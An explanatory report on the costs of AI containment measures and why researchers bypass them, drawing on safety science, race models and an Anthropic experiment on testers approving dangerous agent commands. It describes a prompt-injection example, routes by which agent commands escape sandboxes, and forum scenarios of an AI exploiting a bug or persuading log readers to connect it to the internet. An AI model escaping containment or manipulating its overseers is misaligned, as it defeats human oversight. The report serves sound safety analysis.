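# Whether AI researchers will skip containment measures that get in their way

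## What containment requires of researchers and what it costs them

Containment means setting fixed limits on what an AI system can reach or change while people are still building and testing it. The measures can be technical or procedural. For example, developers may keep a network connection off, prevent the system from writing to a folder, or require two people to agree before anyone copies the model. Developers use these measures because they do not know in advance everything a new model can or will do, and the main way to find out is to run it.

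The barriers that contain an AI system also get in the way of the people running it. Containment takes time, money and some freedom in choosing experiments, and much of that burden falls on researchers and engineers who have other work to finish, which gives them reasons to loosen it. How often they do probably depends a good deal on what each measure takes from them.

The problem is most acute with agents and evaluations. An agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as a command line or a browser. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text, it installs software, edits files and sends requests to other computers. An evaluation is a test of what a model can or will do. Developers often run evaluations before release and with some of the model's safeguards turned off, so containment depends more on the outer barriers, as in the 2026 incident involving Hugging Face,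 a company that hosts AI models.

### What each measure takes away

The basic measure is the sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside it. In Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, the sandbox lets the agent's commands write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any other folders the user has added. Anthropic notes in its documentation that common programming tools may need to write elsewhere, and that some cannot work inside the sandbox at all. On recent versions of Ubuntu, a widely used Linux system, the default security policy can stop the sandbox from working until the user adds an exception.

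AI researchers face a further difficulty because their programs run on graphics processors. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) pointed out in *The AGI Containment Problem* that these chips share memory with the host computer and lack the protections ordinary processors have. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most mental tasks.) A sandbox that works well for an office program may therefore work poorly for a training run.

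Blocking internet access probably changes a researcher's daily work the most. Programmers build software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that other people maintain, and download them from a public store with one command. Without a connection, that command fails. Dataset downloads and tests that call outside services also fail. The usual compromise is an allowlist, a list of the sites that the agent may contact.

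An air gap goes further by completely separating a computer or network from all others, including the internet. Researchers then have to move files on a physical device, and a colleague in another building has to walk over to look at a failed run. Babcock and his co-authors thought air gaps were a significant burden on developers and protected against fewer risks than people assume, since an air gap doesn't stop a model from tampering with its own test results. They also warned that developers might accidentally connect an isolated machine to something while trying to get around a technical problem.

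Permission prompts require a person to approve an agent's next action before it runs, so a researcher has to stay available and can't leave the agent to work overnight. Anthropic lists slower work among the drawbacks, along with approval fatigue, in which people become less attentive after answering many prompts. Sandboxing can reduce this burden. Anthropic promotes its sandbox partly on the ground that an agent working within fixed limits needs to ask for approval far less often.

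Activity monitoring records what an agent does so that someone can notice odd behavior. OpenAI (2026) describes how its own staff use its programming agent, Codex, which can log users' prompts, approval decisions, command results, and each network request that the controls allow or block. Monitoring alone doesn't prevent anything, and researchers may hardly notice it until an alarm goes off and someone has to explain the run. It does require them to use the agent only through the monitored route. OpenAI's staff must log in through the company's workspace, which rules out a quick trial on a personal account.

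The last main measure is restricting access to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, train away its safeguards and pass it on. With restricted access, only a few people can copy the weights, and other researchers use the model through a controlled service. Those researchers can no longer share the weights with a collaborator or load them on a spare machine. Depending on the service, they may also be unable to examine the model's internal activity, as some safety research requires.

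### One task in three set-ups

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to redo an analysis with newer data. The agent needs one table from a public web page and one package from PyPI, the public repository for Python software.

In an open set-up, the agent installs the package, fetches the page and carries on. If the installation fails, it can look up the error and try another version, and the researcher may never hear about it. Open access also exposes the project to attack. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives the example of an agent asked to fix a bug reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The bug report contains a script that sends part of the project's records to an attacker's server when the agent runs it. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads.

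A partly isolated set-up would block that upload, because the attacker's server is not on the allowlist. It also makes the researcher plan ahead. In the cloud version of Codex, a setup script runs with full internet access, and then the agent takes over, by default with no access. The researcher therefore has to include the packages the task needs in the script. If the agent finds halfway through that it needs another one, it cannot download it, and the researcher has to edit the script and start again.

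The researcher can instead switch on limited access. OpenAI supplies an allowlist of about seventy domains, including PyPI, so the package now installs. The web page's domain is not on the list, so the researcher adds it, finds that the page loads its table from a different domain, and adds that too. OpenAI acknowledges that finding the right domains "might take some trial and error". An optional restriction lets the agent read from sites but not submit anything to them. This is sensible, but it breaks any site that shows its table only after someone submits a form.

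Users on OpenAI's forum have reported failures that may have been caused by containment. In the thread *Codex internet access not working*, one user's tests could not reach an outside service, and another user reported the same network error with access switched on and an allowlist in place. Someone suggested that the program had to send its requests explicitly through OpenAI's proxy, the intermediary computer that all traffic passes through. In *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, packages installed properly in a published copy of the environment but failed in the real one, and a user complained of having no interactive terminal for investigating the problem. People post on a help forum when something fails, so these threads don't show how common such problems are. They do show that users often cannot tell whether the restrictions or the program is at fault, and that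 the quickest way to find out is to remove the restrictions.

Researchers can easily remove the isolation. OpenAI's menu includes an option for unrestricted access, and its *Cloud environments* suggests that users who struggle with setup consider running the agent locally, on their own computer. Anthropic's cloud environments allow package stores by default, and when a user changes the network setting, the change reaches running sessions within about a minute. So when something fails, a researcher can fix it faster by giving up the isolation than by keeping it.

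Behind an air gap, the only fast way to get a missing package or web page is to plug in a cable. Otherwise, somebody has to download the package and everything it depends on to a connected computer, in versions that match the isolated machine, then check the files and carry them across. If they miss one, they have to make another trip. A web page arrives as a saved copy with dead links. Most agents also depend on a model running in a company's data centre, so an agent can only work behind the gap if the model's weights are there too, which creates another copy of the weights to guard. An organisation can save researchers much of this work by keeping internal copies of the package store and useful web pages, but somebody then has to maintain those copies.

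### What counts as skipping

People can skip a containment measure in four ways.

- A bypass is a person's decision to switch off or go around a measure that ought to apply. A researcher whose team requires an allowlist, and who picks unrestricted access to get a run finished, has bypassed it.
- An authorised exception is a relaxation that the organisation itself approves, usually so that work can proceed. The same researcher might ask the security team for a week of unrestricted access and get it. The network is just as open as after a bypass, but somebody has weighed the risk, or at least signed for it.
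- Never adopting a measure means that the people in charge could have put it in place and did not. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so a team that leaves it off, with no rule to the contrary, belongs here.
- Carrying on after an alarm means that the measure worked, somebody saw the warning, and the run continued anyway.

A misconfiguration is something else: a measure that is absent or open by mistake, without anyone having decided to drop it. Claude Code again supplies an example. If the sandbox cannot start because a component is missing, the program by default runs the agent's commands without it. A user who turned the sandbox on last month may have no sandbox today and may not have noticed. (A setting makes the program stop instead, and Anthropic points organisations that require the sandbox to it.)

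It can be hard to tell whether someone chose to skip containment or misconfigured it. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may try it again outside. In the ordinary mode, the user sees a prompt labelled as unsandboxed, and anyone who approves it has decided to leave the sandbox, which the employer's rules may or may not permit. But if the user once gave standing approval to that type of command, perhaps months earlier and for some other purpose, the retry runs with no prompt. That looks more like a misconfiguration, because nobody chose to leave the sandbox on that occasion, though it grew out of an earlier wish for fewer prompts.

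The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Less burdensome or better-enforced measures may reduce bypasses but do nothing about a component that fails silently. The distinctions are also hard to draw from outside, since an outsider who sees an open connection in a log cannot tell from the log whether anyone meant to open it. The evidence below, from AI companies, hospitals and nuclear plants, falls under these headings, except for cases where people's intentions are unclear from the record.

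### The argument since 2016

Early writing on containment mostly assumed a superintelligent system and asked what could hold it. One proposal was to let the system answer only a small number of multiple-choice questions, so that it could not persuade people to release it. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy thought this would be effective, but objected that such measures seemed "too burdensome to be implemented by competitive AGI projects", and looked for less demanding ones.

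They sorted containment measures by how much each burdens the work. Light containment is about as much trouble as adopting a software library. Medium containment noticeably slows the system or makes it harder to develop, and heavy containment severely hinders the work or makes the result much less useful. They thought that AI research in 2016 needed only light measures, and that researchers were unlikely to adopt anything more.

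In the follow-up paper, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy expected researchers who believed themselves far from human-level AI to accept only simple and convenient containment. Researchers who knew they were close might accept modest overheads, so long as total costs stayed within the same order of magnitude. In a race, they thought, heavy containment would be out of the question because anyone who used it would fall behind. They worried that a container might work until a researcher broke something essential to its security to get past a limitation. The likely causes were that the container did not work with the tools researchers already used or was too annoying to configure. They also foresaw that developers might ignore or disable tripwires, automatic checks that shut a system down when it behaves strangely, if these seemed to be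 giving false alarms.

The two papers cover three of the four kinds of skipping, and were written years before researchers had many containment measures to skip. Their arguments are based on general experience with software, and neither paper reports any observation of what AI researchers do. The technologies that the 2017 paper classed as light (virtual machines, firewalls, sandboxes) are much the same as those that OpenAI and Anthropic now supply with their agents.

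Users of LessWrong, an internet forum with a long-running discussion of AI risk, continued to debate whether isolating an AI, or "boxing" it, was realistic. In *Is keeping AI "in the box" during training enough?*, tgb (2021) observed that GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time, was in a sense already boxed, because all it did in training was predict a fixed body of text. jimrandomh, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, agreed that training GPT-3 was not dangerous and thought that boxing meant little for a program with so little contact with the outside world, but said that much more capable systems would be different. A system that trains on video games might exploit a bug in a game to take control of the computer running it, or might talk people reading its logs into connecting it to the internet. Another user, George3d6, rejected the idea of a superintelligence confined to one computer,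 arguing that the smartest systems are, and will be, connected to a great deal of physical machinery.

Some forum users defended a stronger claim, that a good sandbox need not reduce performance. They argued that if developers remove the clock, the network functions and every source of randomness, and choose training data that reveals nothing about human beings, the system runs as fast as before but has nothing to learn an escape from. Even a selfish developer would then use the sandbox. Sceptics replied that the system would lose usefulness rather than speed. A system that knows nothing about the world can do mathematics, but it needs chemistry and biology to help cure cancer, knowledge of existing factories to design a better computer chip, and knowledge of people to win an election. Each addition makes the system more valuable but weakens the isolation, and a developer who refuses to make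 these additions competes with others who do make them. The sceptics seem to be right, at least about agents. A model can practise browsing on stored copies of web pages, but at some point its developers will want to see it use the live ones.

OpenAI reached that point in December 2021 with *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions by looking things up on the web. At each step the model received a text summary of the page it was on and issued one command from a short list: search, follow a link, find a phrase, quote a passage, scroll, go back or finish. The team used Microsoft's live Bing engine for the searches because it was already powerful and indexed up-to-date documents. Human judges preferred the best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 per cent of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69 per cent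 of the time. These comparisons don't measure how much the live connection contributed.

OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that giving the model web access created "new risks at train time", since even following a link can have side-effects on the linked site. It judged the model nowhere near capable enough to exploit these side-effects, but expected the risks to grow with capability and said it was working on internal safeguards.

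Jacob Hilton, who led the project, gave the fuller defence in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022). Hilton argued that the more capable a model is, the less access it needs to do harm. Only heavy restriction therefore meaningfully improves safety, and it "imposes large costs on research that are hard to justify". Hilton preferred to assess the risks before each project and monitor the model, and would think hard before training models on tasks that require them to affect the real world.

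Critics on the forum drew the opposite conclusion from the premise. They argued that if a capable model can do great harm with a little access, researchers should restrict access severely, however inconvenient that is. They added that partial restriction also helps, and that early projects set habits for later ones. Defenders answered that a weaker model with a browser is safer than a stronger one that can do the same work from inside a box, and that if a laboratory relies on the box, a single leak could be disastrous. Much of the disagreement is about whether the danger lies mainly in what a model can reach or in how capable it is.

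Under the scheme above, WebGPT is a case of never adopting a measure. No rule required OpenAI to keep the model offline. The team kept a light measure, the fixed list of commands, and published its reasons for rejecting full isolation. OpenAI has since become stricter in one respect, as its staff may not give Codex open-ended access to the internet. The agent can contact expected sites, needs approval for unfamiliar ones and reads web pages from OpenAI's stored copies. Administrators can enforce requirements that individual users cannot override.

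## Theories of why people drop costly safeguards

Administrators can take some of these decisions away from researchers, but many remain. The simplest theory of how a researcher makes them is a comparison of costs. Let c be the cost of following a rule, p the extra chance of an incident if the researcher skips it, L the part of the loss that would fall on the researcher personally, and F the penalty the researcher expects for skipping, allowing for the chance of not getting caught. A self-interested researcher skips the rule when

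c > p × L + F

Losses to other people don't appear in this formula, and with containment they may be most of the loss.

In an example with invented numbers, a rule takes a researcher 20 minutes a day, or 80 hours over a 240-day working year. Skipping it adds a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an incident that would make the researcher lose 200 hours and everyone together, including the researcher, lose the equivalent of 500,000 hours. Nobody checks, so F is zero. By skipping the rule, the researcher saves 80 hours and takes on an expected loss of 12 minutes. The expected loss to everyone is 500 hours, about six times the time saved, but the researcher is still almost 80 hours better off.

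On these numbers, a purely selfish researcher would accept about three seconds of containment a day, while everyone together should be willing to accept about two hours. Penalties alone could close the gap only if they were severe. If the company catches one in ten researchers who skip containment each year, the penalty has to be about as bad for them as 800 hours of extra work, or roughly five months' work.

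The weak point of the example is the probability p. If p is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss to everyone falls to 50 hours, the rule takes more time than it saves, and the researcher is right to skip it. For an AI sandbox, p is a guess, so a researcher's estimate and a security team's could easily differ by a factor of ten without either being unreasonable.

### When the rule is a bad deal

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that computer users who ignore security advice are often making a sensible economic choice. Herley, who worked at Microsoft Research, considered the advice to read web addresses carefully to spot phishing sites, which are fake pages that collect passwords. If this takes each of 180 million online American adults a minute a day, and their time is valued at twice the minimum wage, the advice costs $15.9 billion a year. Herley put direct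 losses from phishing at $60 million.

The comparison also holds when measured in time. Herley estimated that phishing catches 0.37 per cent of users a year and that each victim spends ten hours dealing with it. That averages 2.22 minutes per user per year, whereas following the advice takes 365 minutes. Even if the advice stopped all phishing, it would take 164 times as much of users' time as phishing does. A minute spent checking an address may rarely be a minute of lost wages, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion.

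Herley also pointed out that users don't bear most of the direct losses. American banking rules limit a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the customer reports it within two days, even if the customer was negligent. Many banks refund the full amount, so a user who checks web addresses is mostly protecting the bank.

These two arguments differ in whether obeying the rule leaves people better off overall. Users as a group would be worse off if they all followed phishing advice. In the invented example, everyone gains if the researcher obeys, but the researcher skips the safeguard because other people would bear the harm from an incident. Some containment rules may still be as little worth following as phishing advice. Under Herley's test, the burden of a rule must be smaller than the reduction in risk multiplied by the harm. A rule that blocks harmless downloads for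 a model too weak to misuse them would fail that test.

Warnings can fail the test too. Browsers warn users when a site's security certificate, which confirms its identity, is invalid or out of date. Herley could find no evidence that such a warning had ever saved a user from harm, since attackers mostly do without certificates and so don't trigger it. Users were therefore right to learn to click through. Permission prompts are open to the same criticism if nearly all of them concern harmless actions.

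Herley complains that security experts quote worst-case harm while users respond to average harm. This complaint is harder to apply to containment, where the worst case makes up most of the average. In the example, one bad year in a thousand accounts for all 500 hours, and a researcher who learns from experience will almost certainly never see such a year.

### Rules that pile up

The formula treats each rule on its own. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, studied how people respond to many rules. They interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies, and proposed that each employee has a limited budget of effort for security and complies less once it is exceeded. Sasse, in *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, lists what employees count against this budget: physical and mental effort, delays, failed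 attempts, and the work of restarting the task that the rule interrupted. How burdensome a rule feels matters more than how much time it actually takes.

If this is right, c for any one rule depends on all the other rules. A researcher who has added three domains to an allowlist and answered forty prompts by mid-afternoon may refuse a check they would have readily accepted that morning. Adding a pointless rule can also make a company's researchers less likely to follow a good one.

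Seventeen interviews is a small sample, but *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) reported a compatible result from interviews with 126 employees, whose main reason for not complying was that security got in the way of productive work. Interviews can show what people believe motivates them, but not how much extra effort they will accept before they stop complying, or when a particular researcher will reach that limit.

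*The boundedly rational employee* points out that people also choose how to comply. Someone who approves every permission prompt without reading it obeys the rule but loses most of its benefit. Hospital and office staff have devised many other workarounds that stop short of open refusal.

### How practice drifts

A slow change in what everyone does is harder to notice than a one-off decision to skip a safeguard. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured work as movement inside a space with three edges. Beyond one edge the company goes broke, beyond another the staff have more work than they will accept, and beyond the last the work stops being safe. Managers push people away from the financial edge. The staff move away from overwork as they try small variations in how they do the job and learn which ones save effort. Both pressures tend to move work towards the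 safety edge.

Layers of protection can hide this drift. When several barriers guard against the same accident, removing one has no visible effect, so nobody gets a signal to stop. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a sandbox, an allowlist and a monitoring system each fail independently one time in a hundred. All three fail together one time in a million. One team drops the allowlist because the other barriers remain, and another team switches off the monitoring for the same reason. The chance of total failure is now one in a hundred, ten thousand times higher. Each team's decision is safe only if the other team hasn't made a similar one.

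Rasmussen found this pattern in the loss of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. People in ship design, cargo handling, passenger management and scheduling each tried to keep their own costs down, and none could see how much of the safety margin the others had used up.

Rasmussen thought safety campaigns can counter drift, but only while they continue. When margins are widened, people tend to use up the extra room. Rasmussen preferred to make the edge of safe operation visible and let workers learn to operate near it. This is difficult with AI because nothing visible happens when a new model becomes able to exploit a connection that was harmless with the old one.

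The model of drift leaves out the motives of the person breaking the rule. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, Reason sorts violations largely by motive. Routine violations are habitual shortcuts, like cutting across the grass in a park instead of following the path. People commit optimising violations for excitement or to show off their skill. Situational violations, which Reason also calls necessary violations, happen when nobody can do the job within the rules. Exceptional violations happen in circumstances that neither training nor procedures cover well.

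Reason's best example of a situational violation comes from British Rail. Its rule book forbade shunters, who couple wagons together, from standing between wagons while an engine pushed the wagons into contact. Some couplings were too short to fasten unless the impact was squeezing the buffers, so the only immediate way to connect those wagons was to stand between them as they met. Some shunters died this way each year. Reason thinks such conflicts between the rules and the work develop over time, because organisations respond to each accident by forbidding something, while the actions needed to finish the job stay the same. Workers who first break a rule out of necessity often find that breaking it is also easier, and keep doing it.

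In AI research, giving a model unrestricted internet access because the menu offers it would be a routine violation. Doing so because the allowlist omits a site the task needs would be a situational one. Curiosity about what a model can do with the live internet might count as an optimising motive.

Reason reports a study of 182 operators on a North Sea platform that tested two theories of why people break rules. The first theory, that people break rules unless supervisors catch and punish them, explained 20 per cent of the variation in rule-breaking. The second used four factors: whether people expected to break rules, whether they saw an opportunity to work in a better way, how competent they felt, and how well the work was planned. It explained 64 per cent, and adding supervision and punishment raised this only to 67 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the second theory, since a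 person's own expectation of breaking rules is bound to predict rule-breaking. But it suggests that F matters less than the formula implies, perhaps because people rarely expect to be caught.

### Challenger and the clean record

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986 after O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of its booster rockets, failed. NASA knew that hot gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains the decision to keep flying as normalisation of deviance, the process by which people come to accept a departure from a rule or design because nothing has gone wrong.

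In Vaughan's account, the warnings were easy to discount. Some were mixed. When a flight with damage was followed by one with less or none, engineers believed they had fixed the problem. Some were weak, because an unusual event seemed unlikely to happen again. Others became routine, and engineers took repeated damage as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Each safe return strengthened the belief that erosion was tolerable. NASA grounded the shuttle for faults it considered clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but the schedule left no time to study ambiguous ones thoroughly.

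NASA's reviews should have caught the problem, but they depended on the engineers whose judgement they were reviewing. Project groups supplied the analysis, senior officials relied on it, and each approval became part of the basis for the next. NASA's internal safety staff got their funding and authority from the agency they were checking. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because it kept officials from seeing how serious the problem was even though no one hid anything. A security team that approves exceptions for AI researchers could be in a similar position if its only source of information about the risk is the researcher who wants the exception.

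Most people at NASA were following the rules, and Vaughan thinks this reassured them. In this report's terms, the process was more like a series of authorised exceptions than bypasses. The same was partly true at Tokaimura, the Japanese nuclear fuel plant where managers had written a forbidden shortcut into their instructions before a fatal accident in 1999. A company that counts only bypasses would miss this kind of drift. Seventeen years after *Challenger*, NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia* to foam debris, which it had also learned to tolerate.

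Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated *Challenger*, described the same loosening of the rules for the shuttle's main engines in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. The original rule seems to have certified an engine for a given running time if two sample engines had each run twice that long without failure. Because NASA kept replacing important parts of its engines, it stopped testing whole engines and applied the rule to separate components. Then inspectors found cracks in turbine blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA set the limit for blades at 1,375 seconds. It defended this limit by pointing to one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, half of which would have allowed 1,900 seconds. But two other turbines that ran at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Finally, officials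 argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure, which meant that no engine had ever failed.

Feynman compared relying on earlier flights to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Vaughan replied that nobody at NASA was playing Russian roulette, because engineering analysis and successful flights had convinced them it was safe to fly (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). Both can be right, since people at NASA could have sincerely trusted evidence that was poor.

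A researcher who has skipped a rule 200 times without incident may still be running a serious risk. If each skip carries the same risk r, independently of the others, the chance of 200 clean results is (1 − r) to the power of 200. This falls to 5 per cent when r is about 1.5 per cent, so the record rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only risks above that. The rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, approximates this upper limit as 3/n after n trials with no events. If the true risk were 0.5 per cent per skip, which would be alarming for a serious incident, more than a third of researchers would still get through 200 skips without trouble.

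In the invented example, a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, spread over 240 working days, is about 1 in 240,000 per day. Showing from a clean record that the risk is this low would take 720,000 uneventful days, or 3,000 years of one researcher's work. A large company could collect that many days by pooling records across its staff. An individual researcher can't, and most of the evidence researchers have is their own experience.

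The record is weaker still because a problem could have gone unnoticed after any of the 200 skips. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the safety of medical treatments, advises anyone who finds zero harmful events to ask how thoroughly people looked for them. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, but the researcher set the record with weaker models. For a model released last week, the number of relevant trials may be close to zero. Experience with older models is still some evidence, particularly about whether the surrounding systems are robust, but there is no standard way to decide how much to discount it.

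### Racing to the precipice

Competition adds pressure from outside the team. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest x − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

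A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing to a rival is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the higher chance of winning raises the team's expected payoff by se × ε/μ. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins are now less safe, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss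 are equal at s = μ/(en), which is the equilibrium. If μ/(en) is more than 1, the equilibrium is full safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk. A team with capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1.

If every team has full information, only the top team's lead over the runner-up, Δ, matters. When the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level more than Δ lower. Overtaking would give the runner-up at most about s − Δ, while letting the leader win would give it s(1 − e), where e is the share of a win's value that a team loses if its rival wins instead. The leader therefore lowers its safety to Δ/e, where the runner-up no longer gains by overtaking, and this level is very low when the lead is narrow.

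The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger. More teams usually increase it, but when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large, extra teams reduce it, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. The danger is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Whether private knowledge or full disclosure is more dangerous depends on the model's parameters, and full disclosure can be safer when both μ and enmity are low.

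Racing leaves all the teams worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and gives each team's expected payoff, which is about 0.07 for five teams with e = 1 and full information. If all five could commit to full safety, each would still have a one in five chance of winning, and its expected payoff would be 0.2.

### Does safety always cost speed?

The model assumes that safety slows a team down, with its score falling by one unit for every unit of safety. If the score fell by only half a unit, the effect would be the same as doubling μ. For five hostile teams that know nothing about capabilities, the chance of disaster would then fall from 60 to 20 per cent, and it would reach zero if the score fell by four-tenths of a unit. So even within the model, the chance of disaster depends a good deal on how much the precautions slow teams down.

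Some precautions may not slow anyone down. Anthropic's sandbox, for instance, is meant to save its users from answering prompts. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* argued that teams will have reasons to be safe in some respects just to make their AI effective in the real world. This seems truer of reliability than of containment, because customers notice when an agent deletes their files but can't tell whether the developer tested it behind an allowlist.

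The model also has each team choose its safety level once, in a race with one prize. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) instead models two firms that can adjust their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium, and firms that are equal on safety cannot sustain a slower pace ("pacing"). At intermediate hazards, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety research favours pacing, but it doesn't remove the racing equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

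Repeated games give similar results. In the game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) takes from Domingos and Han, an unsafe move advances a company 1.5 steps and a safe one advances it 1 step. The unsafe move also earns more in that round whatever the rival does, but it adds to a risk that accumulates and can hurt the company later. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates when it makes sense for companies to stay safe in this kind of race, assuming each is either always safe or always unsafe. If the maximum private risk from unsafe work is below about 52 per cent, both companies play unsafe. Between 52 and 92 per cent, there are two equilibria, one where both are safe and one where both are unsafe. Above 92 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe. The thresholds depend on the chosen prizes, but even the lower one is far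 above any risk a researcher would associate with an open network connection.

All of these models treat a company as a single decision-maker, but containment often depends on an individual engineer whose run has just failed. Competition probably affects that engineer through deadlines. When a release date is close, an hour of delay matters more, which raises c, the burden of complying. A manager who wants the result may also be slower to punish an engineer who skipped containment to get it, which lowers the penalty F.

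### Reasons to comply

Liability can move some of the loss back to the people who control the work. In the invented example, an employer pays for the researcher's 80 hours, and the expected loss to everyone is 500. The employer gains from enforcing the rule if it would have to bear more than 16 per cent of the damage. This condition is much easier to meet than making the researcher bear the loss. But the employer's incentive weakens when the damage could exceed what the company is worth, since a bankrupt company cannot pay the rest.

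Reputation works in a similar way if outsiders can find out which teams skip precautions. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which these teams may be exposed, and nobody adopts the products of those that are. *To regulate or not* (2019) uses the same idea and gives a formula for each round's payoff. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and precautions cost a tenth of the market's value, a team with one careful rival earns more in that round by being careful only when the chance of exposure is above one in three. This calculation leaves out the prize for finishing first and the risk of disaster. Skipped containment inside a company probably comes to light much less than a third of the time, unless it causes an incident or the company has to report it.

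Researchers may also fear losing their work, since an incident could end a project or lead the company to withdraw everyone's network access. If an incident would destroy two years of the researcher's work (3,600 hours) on top of the 200 hours in the example, the expected personal loss rises from 0.2 hours to 3.8. That is still far below the 80 hours saved, and the researcher would comply only if the yearly risk seemed higher than about 2 per cent. This fear could matter a great deal just after a well-known accident, when people think the risk is high, and fade as months pass without another.

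Professional norms don't depend on such estimates. A colleague's disapproval is immediate and fairly certain, while accidents and formal penalties are less immediate and less certain. Reason attributes older workers' better compliance partly to the people whose opinions they value, who tend not to condone rule-breaking. Peer pressure can also encourage rule-breaking, and HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists it among the causes of violations. NASA's engineers had strong norms about following procedure, but they still agreed, one flight at a time, that a damaged seal was acceptable.

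## Experiments and usage records on people who supervise AI agents

Permission prompts are a good place to check these theories because the software can log every answer. But careful and careless approvals look the same in the log. To tell them apart, researchers have to insert a command that no attentive person would approve.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people supervising an AI agent would approve a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, away from their own code, and knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed,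 so no dangerous command ever ran.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. Chance alone could move that figure by about two percentage points either way. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, an automated check that reviews an agent's actions in place of the user, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. Testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, or about 5 per cent, which is lower than their overall rate.

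Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue and with the idea of a compliance budget. But it is weaker evidence than the overall figure, because each tester met only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment at random, or how many testers reached 50 prompts. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so the later group may include more people who were careless from the start.

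About six in seven testers in the experiment approved, although the right answer was always to refuse. Their approvals therefore can't be explained by most commands being fine, as a high approval rate in ordinary use could be.

It is less clear how well this number predicts what happens in real work. Developers might refuse more dangerous commands in their own projects, because they have something to lose and probably know the project better than the testers did. A developer can often spot a bad command only by knowing which database is the live one. But they might also refuse fewer, because people tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated, and dangerous commands in real projects are often less obvious than these. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused. If they refused 3 per cent of those, as Claude Code's users do, then refusing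 5 per cent of dangerous commands late in a session is barely better than refusing at random.

Anthropic was also studying its own product. It published the results in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default, and a poor human score helped justify that change. One experiment from outside the company supports the same conclusion. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Yan compared approving each action, leaving the review to a model, and having participants write their own policies beforehand. The policies blocked the least overreach. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to decide while the agent was working, and they explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions that came up.

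### What users approve and what they switch off

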